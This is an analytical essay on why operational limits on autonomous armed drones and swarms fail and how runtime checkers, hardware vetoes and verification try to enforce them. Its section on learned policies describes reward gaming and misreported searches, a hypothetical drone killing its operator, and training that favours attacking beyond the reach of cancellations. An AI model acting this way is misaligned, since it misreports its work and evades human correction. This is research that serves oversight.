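A drone can stay inside its flight area and still search or strike outside it. At an altitude of 200 metres, a camera pointed 10 degrees below the horizon is aimed at ground more than 1,100 metres ahead. A drone 300 metres inside the boundary can therefore detect vehicles 800 metres beyond it.

To find out whether such a vehicle is in the strike area, the software has to add the vehicle's estimated distance and direction to the drone's own position. Errors in those estimates can make the strike limit fail even if the drone's position on the map is exactly right. In the same example, if the drone is 20 metres lower than it calculates, it will place the vehicle about 110 metres too far away.

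The target may also move after the drone has checked that it is inside the strike area. A truck driving at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds. If the drone follows the truck through terminal guidance but checks the boundary only once, before the dive, it may hit the truck outside the area. A drone that keeps checking could break off the attack, but its designers then have to decide where it should go instead.

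The weapon's effects extend beyond the point of impact. If fragments can injure people 50 metres away, an explosion 20 metres inside the boundary endangers people outside it. The drone may also miss, as one did in Zaporizhzhia when it hit an apartment building.

| Limit | What the drone must know | How it can fail even if the drone knows its own position |
|---|---|---|
| Flight area | Its own position and speed | The drone is too fast to turn in time |
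| Search area | What ground the camera covers | The camera sees across the boundary |
| Strike area | Where the target is | The software misjudges the distance, or the target moves |
| Area of effects | Where the weapon will explode and how far the effects reach | The drone misses, or fragments cross the boundary |

An operator who draws one shape on a map needs to know which of these areas it limits. The fourth matters most for keeping harm out of the village, and limiting the other three is only a means of limiting the fourth.

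### Attack drones that crossed into other countries

In March 2026, apparently Ukrainian drones came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours while Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). One hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga. Officials suspected Russian interference with satellite navigation. Military Times adds that some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and long flights can magnify small errors. A drone that flies 3 degrees off course for 1,000 kilometres ends up about 52 kilometres from its planned route.

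The clearest official explanation comes from Finland, where police and border guards investigated four armed Ukrainian drones, all of the same type, found in March and April. According to The Straits Times' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*, the investigators concluded that strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course. They carried out technical examinations and exchanged information with Ukraine, as ABC Color's *Finlandia confirma que los drones caídos en primavera fueron desviados electrónicamente* (2026) reports.

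Jamming and wind can make each other worse. When jamming stops a drone from finding its position, the drone can still hold its compass heading but cannot measure how far the wind is pushing it sideways. A crosswind of 10 metres per second moves it 6 kilometres in ten minutes.

Officials disagree about whether Russia diverted the drones on purpose. Ukraine's foreign minister said on 10 May that investigations had proved it did (Rushton, *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia*). The Finnish finding did not include deliberate diversion. Jamming can make a drone lose its way but doesn't steer it to a chosen place, whereas spoofing might. When a NATO jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia on 19 May, the Estonian military reported both jamming and spoofing by Russia (Global News, *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace*, 2026). Ukraine apologised and again accused Russia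 of redirecting its drones. Latvia also blamed Russian electronic warfare for a drone that NATO jets shot down in August, though the Latvian armed forces did not initially identify the drone's origin (Gulf News, *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace*).

Later cases are less clear. On the night of 10 to 11 November, two drones crossed Latvia's eastern border for a minute or two, while a third flew in from Lithuania and continued towards Estonia. Latvia's defence ministry (2026), in *Naktī uz 11. novembri Latvijas gaisa telpā ielidojuši trīs bezpilota lidaparāti*, did not give the drones' origin or a cause for the incursions. Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, reported that another drone briefly entered Latvia on 27 November and that the military had not identified its origin.

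A drone may also cross a border because someone sent it there, in which case its navigation may have worked perfectly. Fakti.bg's *Another Violation of NATO Airspace* reports that Poland accused Russia of deliberately sending a drone into Polish airspace in November. Deutschlandfunk's *Drohne dringt während russischer Angriffe auf die Ukraine in polnischen Luftraum ein* (2026) reports that the drone carried cameras and spent several minutes over a border town with an important rail link to Ukraine.

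None of these accounts describes a swarm. The Ukrainian attack drones appear to have flown individually on routes programmed before launch, even when many flew on the same night. The Finnish cases are good evidence that interference can carry armed drones into a country nobody meant to attack. They don't show how often this happens, because the number of drones that stayed on course is not public. Whether any of the drones had a geofence is also unknown, so the cases are evidence of navigation errors rather than failed geofences. A geofence that relied on the same wrong position would probably not have stopped them.

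### Can cameras and wide margins solve the problem?

Engineers can reply that much of this is avoidable. A drone with a good camera and a recent map can correct its inertial estimate every few seconds, so the error does not build up for ten minutes. Sanna Kaasalainen, who directs navigation research at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute, has called for tests of methods that do not depend on satellites, according to Inside GNSS's *Finland Strengthening Navigation Security Across Baltic*. The study of simulated swarms also recommends checking GPS positions against other sensors. A wider margin can cover any remaining error.

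This works well for a daytime flight over distinctive ground, but less well for the valley at dawn. A thermal camera would help in the dark, but the stored map would then have to show features recognisable in a thermal image. Extra cameras and processors also add weight, cost and power consumption, which matter for a weapon that destroys itself when it strikes.

A wide margin shrinks the area that drones can strike. In the valley, a 450-metre margin removes about a third of it, and enemy crews who notice that drones never attack near the edge can park their launchers there. Operators may respond by drawing a larger rectangle, which cancels the margin's protection. Maintaining a margin can also mean destroying the drone. On 1 November 2026, Latvian soldiers blew up their own interceptor drone as it approached the Russian border, to rule out an accidental crossing, according to ERR's *Lätil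 ebaõnnestus Venemaalt tulnud õhuobjekti allavõtmine püüdurdrooniga* (2026).

A fixed margin is either too wide while satellite reception is good or too narrow once reception has been lost for a while. Instead, the drone should keep estimating its possible error and widen the margin as that error grows, and it should not be allowed to attack once the error exceeds a hard limit. If the valley's operator set that limit at 450 metres, a drone with only inertial navigation could attack for five minutes after its last reliable position. The rule would work for jamming, because the drone can detect when it loses the signal. With spoofing, the drone might never start counting the five minutes unless another sensor revealed that its position was false.

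## Why might limits on time, targets and number of attacks fail?

A time limit is easier to enforce than a geofence, because the drone needs only a clock. But a drone can stay within its time window and still kill someone who arrived after the operator last checked the area. Boulanin and colleagues warn that autonomy puts more time between the decision to use force and its consequences. During that time, the operator's knowledge of the area goes out of date.

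### How quickly knowledge of an area ages

Suppose people come to a spot at random, on average once every 20 minutes. The chance that nobody has come in the $t$ minutes since the last look is

$$P = e^{-t/20}$$

This gives a 78% chance that nobody has come after 5 minutes, 11% after 45 minutes and 5% after an hour. The time is counted from the operator's last look at the spot, which may come well before the window opens. The valley mission's window lasts from 05:30 to 06:15. If the operator last saw pictures of the spot at 05:00, a strike at 06:15 relies on information that is 75 minutes old, and the chance that nobody has come is about 2%.

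Visitors also leave. If each stays 10 minutes on average, the chance that the spot is empty an hour after the look is about 61%. The chance is the same for a spot that nobody ever looked at, so by then the look is practically useless for knowing who is there.

In practice, people arrive less regularly than this. A bus or the end of a curfew can bring many people at once. In a mission with several attacks, the first explosion also changes who is nearby, because some people flee and others come to help.

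If closing the valley road cuts arrivals to one every 200 minutes, the chance that nobody comes during the 45-minute window is 80%. With the road open, the operator would have to shorten the window to about four and a half minutes to get the same chance.

Short time windows can make drones less useful militarily. Fire Shadow, a British loitering munition, could stay in the air for six hours, according to Forces News' *Loitering Munitions*, and a window of a few minutes would leave most of that time unused. An operator who wants a longer window needs fresh pictures during the mission, which the law of armed conflict may also require. Without them, the window should depend on how quickly the area fills with people, not on how long the battery lasts.

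### When the time runs out

In the valley, munitions that have not attacked by 06:15 fly to a landing point 5 kilometres south of the strike area. The flight from the area's northern edge is 9 kilometres and takes five minutes at 30 metres per second, or ten against a headwind of 15 metres per second. A munition could therefore land at 06:25, still carrying its warhead, five minutes before the road reopens.

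The fuze determines how dangerous a landed munition is. Shephard's *SOF Week 2025* reports Teledyne FLIR's claim that the operator can disarm its Rogue 1 drone during or after flight and that an indicator shows when it is safe to approach. The indicator does not help someone who doesn't know what it means, such as a farmer who finds the drone in a field.

Other loitering munitions, such as the Israeli Delilah, cannot land, and they self-destruct if the mission ends without an attack. That explosion also needs a safe location. If the software counts only attacks as strikes, a munition whose timer expires above the village could blow up there without breaking the no-strike limit.

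There are few public figures on how often self-destruction fails. Breiner and Ferran's 2024 study for NATO's munitions safety centre, *L-297 Loitering Munitions*, found that no existing safety programme fits loitering munitions well, partly because crews can retrieve and reuse them. Breiner and Ferran also knew of no loitering munition developed to meet airworthiness certification.

Even for older weapons, failure in combat is hard to measure. *Munitions System Reliability* (2005), a US Defense Science Board task force report, had to examine how to assess it soundly. Britain's National Audit Office called Fire Shadow's success rate "lower than desired", but that rate describes the whole weapon. Human Rights Watch published a still from a November 2025 video of a quadcopter on the ground with an apparently unexploded munition, which shows that the problem exists but not how often it occurs.

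A small failure rate would matter in a swarm. Suppose, for illustration, that self-destruction fails 5% of the time. If three of the valley's eight munitions had already attacked and the other five had to self-destruct, the chance that at least one of the five failed would be 23%.

### Why most detections can be wrong

Even an accurate recognition program, or classifier, can be wrong most of the time when the permitted targets are rare.

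Suppose the drones examine 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are rocket launchers. The classifier detects 95% of the launchers and mistakes 2% of the other vehicles for launchers. On average, it correctly labels 9.5 launchers and wrongly labels 19.8 other vehicles, so the share of its detections that are right is

$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 19.8} = 32\%$$

If the drones attacked the first three detections, they would hit one launcher and two other vehicles on average. They would still obey the limit of three attacks and, according to the software's classifications, the limit on target type.

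The result depends heavily on how many other vehicles are around:

| Vehicles examined | Launchers among them | False alarms | Detections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 84% |
| 50 | 10 | 2% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.05% | 95% |

Closing a road can move a mission from the first row to the third without any change to the software. If the road stayed open, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about a fortieth of the original to do slightly better than closing the road does.

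Test results can hide the problem. If a company tests the same classifier on 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, 98% of its detections will be right. An operator may read that figure in a brochure, but over ordinary traffic only 32% of the drones' detections will be right.

Even with a minimum recognition score, a drone can still mistake a tractor for a launcher. A classifier score of 0.90 doesn't mean that the object has a 90% chance of being a launcher. Raising the minimum reduces false alarms but makes the drones miss more real launchers. Taking more pictures of the same object can also increase the risk of a false match. If one picture above the minimum is enough for a match, and each picture of a tractor has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, ten pictures have about an 18% chance of producing at least one.

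### Camouflage and unfamiliar views

The 95% and the 2% would also change from one mission to the next, because classifiers work best on objects that look like their training pictures. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on 303 pictures of camouflaged ones. They scored the detector from 0 to 100 on whether it found each vehicle, identified its type and drew an accurate box around it. The score fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. Branches and nets caused the largest drops, because they break up a vehicle's outline.

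The score rose to 69.9 when Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures, and even plain black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6. Most of the test pictures were close-ups taken at ground level, with the vehicles clearly visible. The detector mainly struggled to tell similar types apart, which a limit on target types requires it to do. The task would probably be harder from a drone, but the study used only one detector and few pictures.

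Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested views from the air in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. They ran eight families of publicly available detectors, with no training on military images, on new footage from military sites in France and Norway. The detectors only had to mark people and vehicles, not identify their type. The best score from the air was 27.1%, and on a stricter measure no detector scored above 10% for small objects.

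These scores exaggerate the failure somewhat, because a detector could lose credit for drawing a box that left out a tank's barrel even though it had found the tank. Armed forces also train their software on their own pictures, a step Liezenga and colleagues conclude is still essential. But such pictures don't always cover the conditions of a mission. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and Chowdhury (2026) had to create night, thermal and obscured versions of a set of military drone pictures because the original set lacked that variety.

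Distant objects inevitably look small in a drone's images. Liezenga and colleagues count an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels. To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a truck 6 metres long appears 32 pixels long from about 190 metres away. A drone flying towards the truck at 30 metres per second covers that distance in about six seconds, so it has little time to use its clearest images.

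A classifier can also rely on the wrong feature. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes software whose top label for a whaling ship was civilian training ship, at 28%, followed by military patrol boat, at 20%. A map of the pixels that influenced the result showed that the harpoon had raised the military score. Similarly, a classifier might mistake a farmer's truck carrying a bundle of pipes for a rocket launcher.

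### Deliberate deception

An enemy who knows that classifiers depend on familiar features can change how its vehicles look. In 2026 Russian forces painted black-and-white stripes on trucks that Ukrainian drones were hunting. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* quotes Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, who thinks the paint may work until someone retrains the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. He adds that the Russians can then change the pattern. But Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) notes that the paint is useless against thermal cameras and makes trucks more conspicuous to human pilots. Neither article has figures on how many drones the paint has fooled.

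Software can also design camouflage patterns. *VFACamou* (2026) describes camouflage that matches the surroundings and is meant to keep working as a drone changes altitude and angle. The camouflage significantly reduced detection rates across several detectors.

Engineers could respond by making classifiers less strict, so that a repainted truck still counts as military. The danger is that civilian vehicles would then count as military too. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that software that has learned to recognise military buses should not extend this to school buses. When military and civilian vehicles look alike, no minimum score lets the software recognise the disguised military ones and still exclude the civilian ones.

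Decoys exploit the opposite error. Chinese companies advertise inflatable tanks, aircraft and missile launchers, some with imitation heat and radio signatures. Some of the aircraft cost only several hundred dollars, according to TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) reports that one purpose is to force Ukraine to use intelligence resources to verify each target. A drone that picks its own target skips that verification unless its designers have built in some other check.

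Russian troops have put uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns on pickup trucks beside roads in occupied Ukraine. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says there is no reliable data on whether this works. If it does, a Ukrainian drone would waste its munition on a mannequin and could explode near passing civilian vehicles, which use some of the roads where these drones look for targets.

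Enemies can also disguise a target as something harmless. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulated a team of four drones that defended an area against intruders, with language models making the decisions. When the intruders looked like birds, even the more capable of two models dropped them from pursuit in 59 to 61% of decisions, compared with 1 to 16% without the disguise. Adding a one-sentence warning to the instructions reduced this to between 0 and 25%. The models saw reference pictures rather than views from a moving camera, so the rates would differ in flight. The warning worked because its writers knew which disguise to expect. If an operator warned a strike drone that launchers might look like delivery trucks, the drone could become more likely to attack real ones.

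### A correct label says nothing about who is nearby

The AI-controlled drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia probably recognised the propane tanks correctly, but people were close to them. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from this kind of system.

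Residents have since covered gas tanks with tarpaulins so that drones will not recognise the shape, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur. The article also quotes the Austrian colonel Markus Reisner as saying that a human pilot can hesitate or change course at the last moment. The limit on target type does not make software do the same. Its designers would also have to program it to look for people around the target and give it a rule for what to do when it finds them.

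The problem is greater when the targets are people. Kayser and Pletsch point out that a person's legal status can change with the situation and their actions. A soldier's uniform doesn't show whether the soldier is about to surrender or shoot.

### How a swarm can exceed its limit on attacks

A limit on the number of attacks needs no recognition, only a count, but the drones have to share it. Suppose the valley's swarm has used one of its three attacks when a ridge cuts the radio contact between two groups of drones. Each group's record shows that two attacks remain. If both groups use them, the total is

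$$1 + 2 + 2 = 5$$

More generally, if the limit is $N$, the swarm has used $u$ attacks and it splits into $g$ groups, the total can reach

$$u + g\,(N - u)$$

as long as there are enough munitions. With three groups it would be seven. No drone has miscounted, and every record shows at most three attacks.

The valley's rule on link loss only partly limits the damage. A group that has also lost contact with the operator must stop attacking after 60 seconds, but two drones can easily begin their dives in that time.

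The attack count can also fail without a split. If one attack remains and two drones begin their dives in the same half-second, each starts before the other's message arrives, and the swarm makes four attacks instead of the permitted three. Requiring every drone to get permission before it dives would prevent this, but the delay could give a launcher time to drive away.

Fixed quotas remove the need for a shared count. In the valley, the operator could give three of the eight munitions one attack permission each before launch, and no drone could dive without one. The swarm could then make no more than three attacks, however the network broke up. But if all the launchers are in the north and two of the three permissions are in the south, the swarm may make only one attack. If a drone with a permission crashes, that permission is lost.

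Letting drones pass permissions to one another makes better use of the permissions, but it again allows errors in the number of attacks. If a drone deletes its permission before sending it and the message gets lost, neither drone has it. If the drone keeps its permission until the other confirms receipt, both may hold it for a while, and if the confirmation gets lost, both may use it. The first method is better for a limit that must hold, because a lost message then leads to one fewer attack than allowed rather than one too many.

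Ullah and colleagues provide some evidence on how drone teams perform with poor radio links. Intruders got through in 15% of runs against drones that divided tasks by auction, 32% against drones under a central commander and 29% against drones that each chose their own tasks. When radio range was short, the rate rose by 18 percentage points for the team with a commander (plausible range 1 to 36) and changed by at most 5 points for the auction team. But the experiment measured how well the drones divided up the defence and set no limit on attacks.

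Operators also need to know what counts as an attack. If the software counts only confirmed hits and half of all dives miss, a limit of three attacks would allow about six dives, and each miss still causes an explosion. The count should therefore go up when a dive begins.

### How goals outweigh soft limits

Planning software weighs a soft limit against the value of the goal, so someone can weaken the limit without changing it, by raising that value. Suppose the operator sets a hard limit of 06:15 but would like attacks to begin before 06:00, and the planner deducts half a point for every minute after 06:00. If a launcher is worth 5 points, a late attack has a positive score until 06:10. If a commander then doubles the launcher's value to stress its importance, the score stays positive until 06:20, and only the hard limit prevents an attack after 06:15.

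Penalties also imply a rate of exchange between successes and mistakes. Suppose a programmer gives 10 points for hitting a launcher and deducts 50 for hitting any other vehicle. If $p$ is the chance that the object is a launcher, attacking has a positive expected score when

$$10p - 50(1-p) > 0$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above 83%. Software that follows this rule will accept up to one wrong vehicle for every five launchers. A commander might reject that ratio if someone stated it openly, but in the code it is only a pair of numbers.

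It also matters who can change the numbers. Ullah and colleagues compared language models that could choose only from prepared settings with models that could set the weights themselves, and so could drop an intruder altogether by reducing its value to zero. When a cheap model could set the weights, intruders got through 38 percentage points more often than when it could only choose from prepared settings. A more capable model that could set the weights did about as well as the cheap model restricted to prepared settings, so the extra authority was harmful or, at best, no help.

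### When a learned policy earns its reward the wrong way

A learned policy is trained to earn a reward, which may differ from what its designers wanted. In a mild case, the racing drones of Pasumarti and colleagues slowed down once their opponent had crashed, which earned them points but did not produce the fastest race.

Similar behaviour could undermine a search. Suppose designers reward the scout drones in the valley for the area their cameras cover. The drones can increase their reward by flying higher, where each picture shows more ground but a launcher is too small to recognise. They would then report that they had searched the whole valley and found nothing, even if a launcher was there.

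The best-known story of this kind is also hypothetical. The US Air Force's head of AI testing described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defences and killed its operator because the operator sometimes told it not to attack. Kayser and Pletsch report that the Air Force denied the test had ever taken place, but they argue that what matters is that it could have, since AI is known for doing things its programmers did not intend. That is a reasonable warning, but the story is not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. A hard limit that allowed the drone to target only air defences would also have protected the operator.

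A less dramatic version would be harder to prevent. Suppose the valley's munitions learned in a simulator where operators cancelled some attacks and drones received no reward for those. Suppose also that attacks launched from behind the ridge succeeded more often because cancellations could not reach the drones there. Training would then make the drones more likely to attack from behind the ridge. In the real mission, the link-loss rule would not prevent such an attack, because it allows 60 seconds without contact.

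## Can engineers build limits that hold?

Engineers can make some limits hold even when nobody can predict what the planning software will do. They add a second, much simpler component that checks each command before the drone carries it out and overrides any that would break a hard limit. This method, called runtime assurance, works well for limits on movement but much less well for limits on what a drone may attack.

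### How runtime assurance works

A drone with runtime assurance repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The planner, which may be a learned policy or a language model, proposes a command such as a turn.
2. The checker predicts where the command would take the drone.
3. If the drone could still reach a safe state afterwards, the checker passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the checker replaces it with a backup manoeuvre that engineers have tested in advance, such as hovering or a level turn.

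Some fighter jets already use such a system to avoid flying into the ground. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system monitors the terrain and the jet's path. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the jet up.

If a checker blocks every command that would take the drone across a boundary, engineers only have to get the checker right. A learned policy may find strange ways to earn its reward, but it can't fly the drone across the boundary while the checker works.

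According to *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), a swarm could in theory keep the chance of a hazardous failure below one in ten million per hour, but only if the monitor's coverage, roughly the share of dangerous faults it catches, exceeds 99.91%. The monitor has not yet been tested on real hardware.

### Slowing down before the boundary

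A checker that reacts only at the boundary reacts too late, because a drone needs room to stop or turn. A control barrier function solves this problem by restricting the drone more as it gets closer. Engineers choose a function $h$ that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. For a geofence, $h$ can be the distance to the boundary in metres. The controller must then always satisfy

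$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that engineers choose. When the drone flies towards the boundary, $\dot h$ is negative, so the rule limits its approach speed to $\alpha h$.

With $\alpha$ = 0.1 per second, the drone may approach the boundary at up to 30 metres per second from 300 metres away, 10 from 100 metres and 1 from 10 metres. At the boundary, the permitted approach speed is zero. The drone can still fly along the boundary or away from it at full speed, because neither reduces $h$. In most designs, the software picks the permitted command closest to the one the planner proposed.

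The rule works only if the drone can physically obey it. A drone flying straight at the boundary at 30 metres per second, from 300 metres away, has to slow its approach by about 3 metres per second in the first second. A quadcopter can brake that hard, but a fixed-wing drone banked at 30 degrees would still be approaching at 29.5 metres per second after one second of turning, and the rule allows only 27.

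Engineers can avoid this by instead defining $h$ as the closest the drone would come to the boundary if it began its backup turn now. The turn takes the drone about 160 metres closer, so $h$ is 140 metres when the drone is 300 metres from the boundary and 10 metres when it is 170 metres away.

### The F-16 flight tests

Singletary and colleagues used this second approach in a system called Guardrails. They tested it in September 2024 on the VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, which flew 14 test scenarios over five flights. As far as they know, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

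Guardrails does not apply the inequality above directly. It keeps predicting what would happen if the jet began a level 180-degree turn, and mixes the pilot's command with the command for that turn:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

Here $h$ is the smallest safety margin during the predicted turn, and $\beta$ sets how early the system intervenes. When the aircraft is far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. It rises to 1 when the margin reaches zero, and the backup turn then takes over completely.

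In the geofence trial, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. After about 25 seconds, Guardrails began to bank the jet, turning it parallel to the boundary. For roughly the next 25 seconds, the pilot tried to roll the jet across the line. Guardrails, by then almost fully in control, reduced these commands enough to keep the jet inside. In a later test of about ten minutes, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the geofence, an altitude floor and a limit on g-forces. The geofence and the floor held. The jet briefly exceeded the g-limit by a fraction of a g because its response to commands was more complicated than in the model.

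These results rest on several assumptions:

- **Position.** Guardrails takes the jet's reported position as correct. None of the tests fed it a false one, which would have made it defend the wrong line.
- **Movement.** The model treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind.
- **Control authority.** Guardrails must be able to override the pilot, and the jet must be able to fly the backup turn within its limits on roll and g-forces.

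The pilot could also take back control, and did so to end one of the tests. That override makes sense with a person on board, but on an autonomous drone, the planner must not be able to switch off the checker in the same way.

The tests are strong evidence that a checker can enforce a geofence against deliberate attempts to cross it, but they involved only one aircraft, so they did not cover limits that depend on other aircraft.

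### Keeping the drones of a swarm apart

A drone can check a geofence on its own, but to keep its distance from other drones it needs to know where they are going. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, tested a solution outdoors with eight quadcopters. Each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach within the next four seconds, with an allowance for GPS error, and broadcast it to the others. If another drone's box overlapped its own, the drone braked and hovered.

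To imitate a faulty planner, the ground station ordered all the drones to fly to the same point at the same altitude. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened.

They managed this even though only about 60% of the messages arrived. If each message has an independent 40% chance of getting lost, the chance that at least one of five arrives is

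$$1 - 0.4^5 = 99\%$$

Jamming would break this assumption, because it can block all five at once. Delays are also a problem, because the slowest message took about 2.8 seconds, leaving little more than a second of the four-second forecast. Phillips and colleagues calculate that the drones' processors could handle a swarm of almost 4,000, but that the radio network would fail with far fewer. Any other limit that drones enforce together, such as a shared count of attacks, would have the same weakness.

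Tests like this are rare. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent papers on swarms and found that 8% included an outdoor experiment and only 1% included one with more than three drones.

### Guarded Swarms

If the checker is ordinary software, an attacker who takes over the drone's computer may be able to disable it. Guarded Swarms, a design from researchers in Germany and Italy, therefore puts the last safeguard outside the digital system, in analogue circuits between the flight controller and the motors. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes circuits that limit thrust and tilt, react to nearby obstacles, shut down an overheating drone and provide an emergency stop. Each circuit can block a command without software. If a circuit stops one drone, the rest of the swarm can continue.

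A separate software layer decides when a mission may begin. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) tested both layers in a scenario where two drones and a ground vehicle defended a coast against an intruding drone. Radar and a radio detector had to agree within three seconds, a camera had to confirm the object, and a supervisor had to authorise a response to that threat. The authorisation expired after 15 seconds and did not cover any other target.

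The researchers tested all of this in simulation and built no safety hardware. The autopilot was real software, but the vehicles and sensors were simulated, a script replaced the supervisor, and a program replaced the analogue board. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, propose enforcing authorisation on a programmable chip as well, but they have not yet built a prototype.

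The most useful tests deliberately broke part of the system:

| What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| Supervisor refused authorisation | No mission in 20 runs |
| Compromised control software had to apply the safety board's veto itself | Drone hit a building in 10 of 10 runs |
| Same software, but a separate gate applied the veto | No collision in 10 runs |
| Fake sensor data | System confirmed a non-existent threat in every run, but launched a mission only if the supervisor authorised it |
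| Fake mission inserted after the authorisation step | Drone set off without authorisation in every run, and the safety board stopped it before it hit a building |

The second and third rows differ only in which component enforces the veto. A checker is of little use if the software it checks can ignore the veto.

In the last row, the limit on movement held but the requirement for human authorisation failed. The safety board could detect a building ahead but had no information about whether anyone had approved the flight.

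In an early version, an authorisation stayed valid for its full 15 seconds, and each new sighting of the intruder created a new mission. As a result, the software sent both drones after the same intruder and they collided. The researchers fixed this by assigning each target only once. In an armed swarm, the same error could allow several attacks under one approval.

The number of runs is small. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28%, and twenty with a rate of up to 16%. The design's main claim, that the board would survive a takeover of the drone's computer, is also untested, because the simulated board ran on the same computer as the software it was supposed to be independent of.

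A circuit that keeps a loitering munition away from obstacles would also stop it from hitting its target, so something has to switch the circuit off for the final dive. If software does this, an attacker who controls the software can do it too.

### Can engineers verify a swarm before it flies?

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system cannot reach a forbidden state. In one common method, model checking, a program searches all the states of a simplified model for a path to a forbidden one. If no path exists, the limit holds for that model. Simulations and field tests, by contrast, cover only the runs that engineers try, as *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) points out.

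Swarms are hard to model-check because each added robot multiplies the number of possible states. On a grid of 8 by 8 cells, one robot can be in 64 places. Three robots have 64³, or 262,144, joint positions, and eight have about 280 trillion. Including headings, battery levels or undelivered messages multiplies these numbers again. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) reports that earlier analyses of a swarm on such a grid could not go beyond three robots. According to *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), researchers could check models close to the robots' actual control programs only for fewer than four robots.

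*Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) describes shrinking the problem for identical robots by recording how many are in each state, but not which ones. For twelve identical drones with ten possible states each, this reduces a trillion joint states to 293,930. If the twelve are four scouts and eight munitions, the program has to count each type separately, and there are about 17 million joint states. The more the drones differ from one another, the less this method reduces the number of states.

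A proof for twelve drones may not hold for eleven, which matters when operators expect to lose some. Some methods therefore cover any number of drones. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) looks for a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which adding more cannot change the result, but such a number does not always exist. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes checks such as whether two agents can ever be in a restricted area at once, however many agents the system has.

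Proofs that cover swarms of any size use simplified models of the robots' behaviour, while models close to real control programs have covered only a handful of robots. Researchers can also build a model from simulation data, as in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), which groups measurements into a few levels to keep the number of states manageable. A proof about such a model applies to real robots only to the extent that the simulator is realistic.

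Simulation can still find errors that nobody thought to look for. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, had language models suggest possible flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots, and then test the suggestions in a simulator. After experts had checked the results, 105 previously unknown flaws remained. Several of those in PX4 affect geofences:

- If the operator adds a no-fly zone after loading a mission, the autopilot accepts the zone but may not recheck the route, so the drone can fly into it.
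- If the operator moves the home point into a no-fly zone, an order to return can send the drone there.
- In a narrow gap between two no-fly zones, the drone can leave one by entering the other and keep going back and forth.
- The autopilot accepts a circular boundary with a radius of zero or less.

The first flaw matters especially to operators who want to close off a village during a mission. The drone can determine its position, and the new boundary is correct, but the software does not apply that boundary to the route already loaded.

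Engineers need about 3,000 test runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Even then, the result applies only to missions similar to the ones they tested. Law or military policy may require testing before a weapon enters service, but a later software update can introduce new flaws.

### When the guarantee fails

The mathematical guarantee that $h$ never falls below zero holds only if the inputs are correct, the model is accurate and the software is intact, and each of these conditions can fail in practice.

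Wrong inputs are the hardest to detect. A spoofed drone may calculate that it is 400 metres inside its boundary when it is already outside, and the checker will let it continue. A clock can also supply a wrong input. When Borghoff and colleagues froze the safety board's clock, the board kept relying on sensors that had stopped sending data. A frozen clock could keep the valley mission's time window open long after 06:15.

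A software change can make a limit fail even without an attacker. If an update lets the drone fly faster but nobody changes the speed in the checker's model, the checker will start the backup turn too late.

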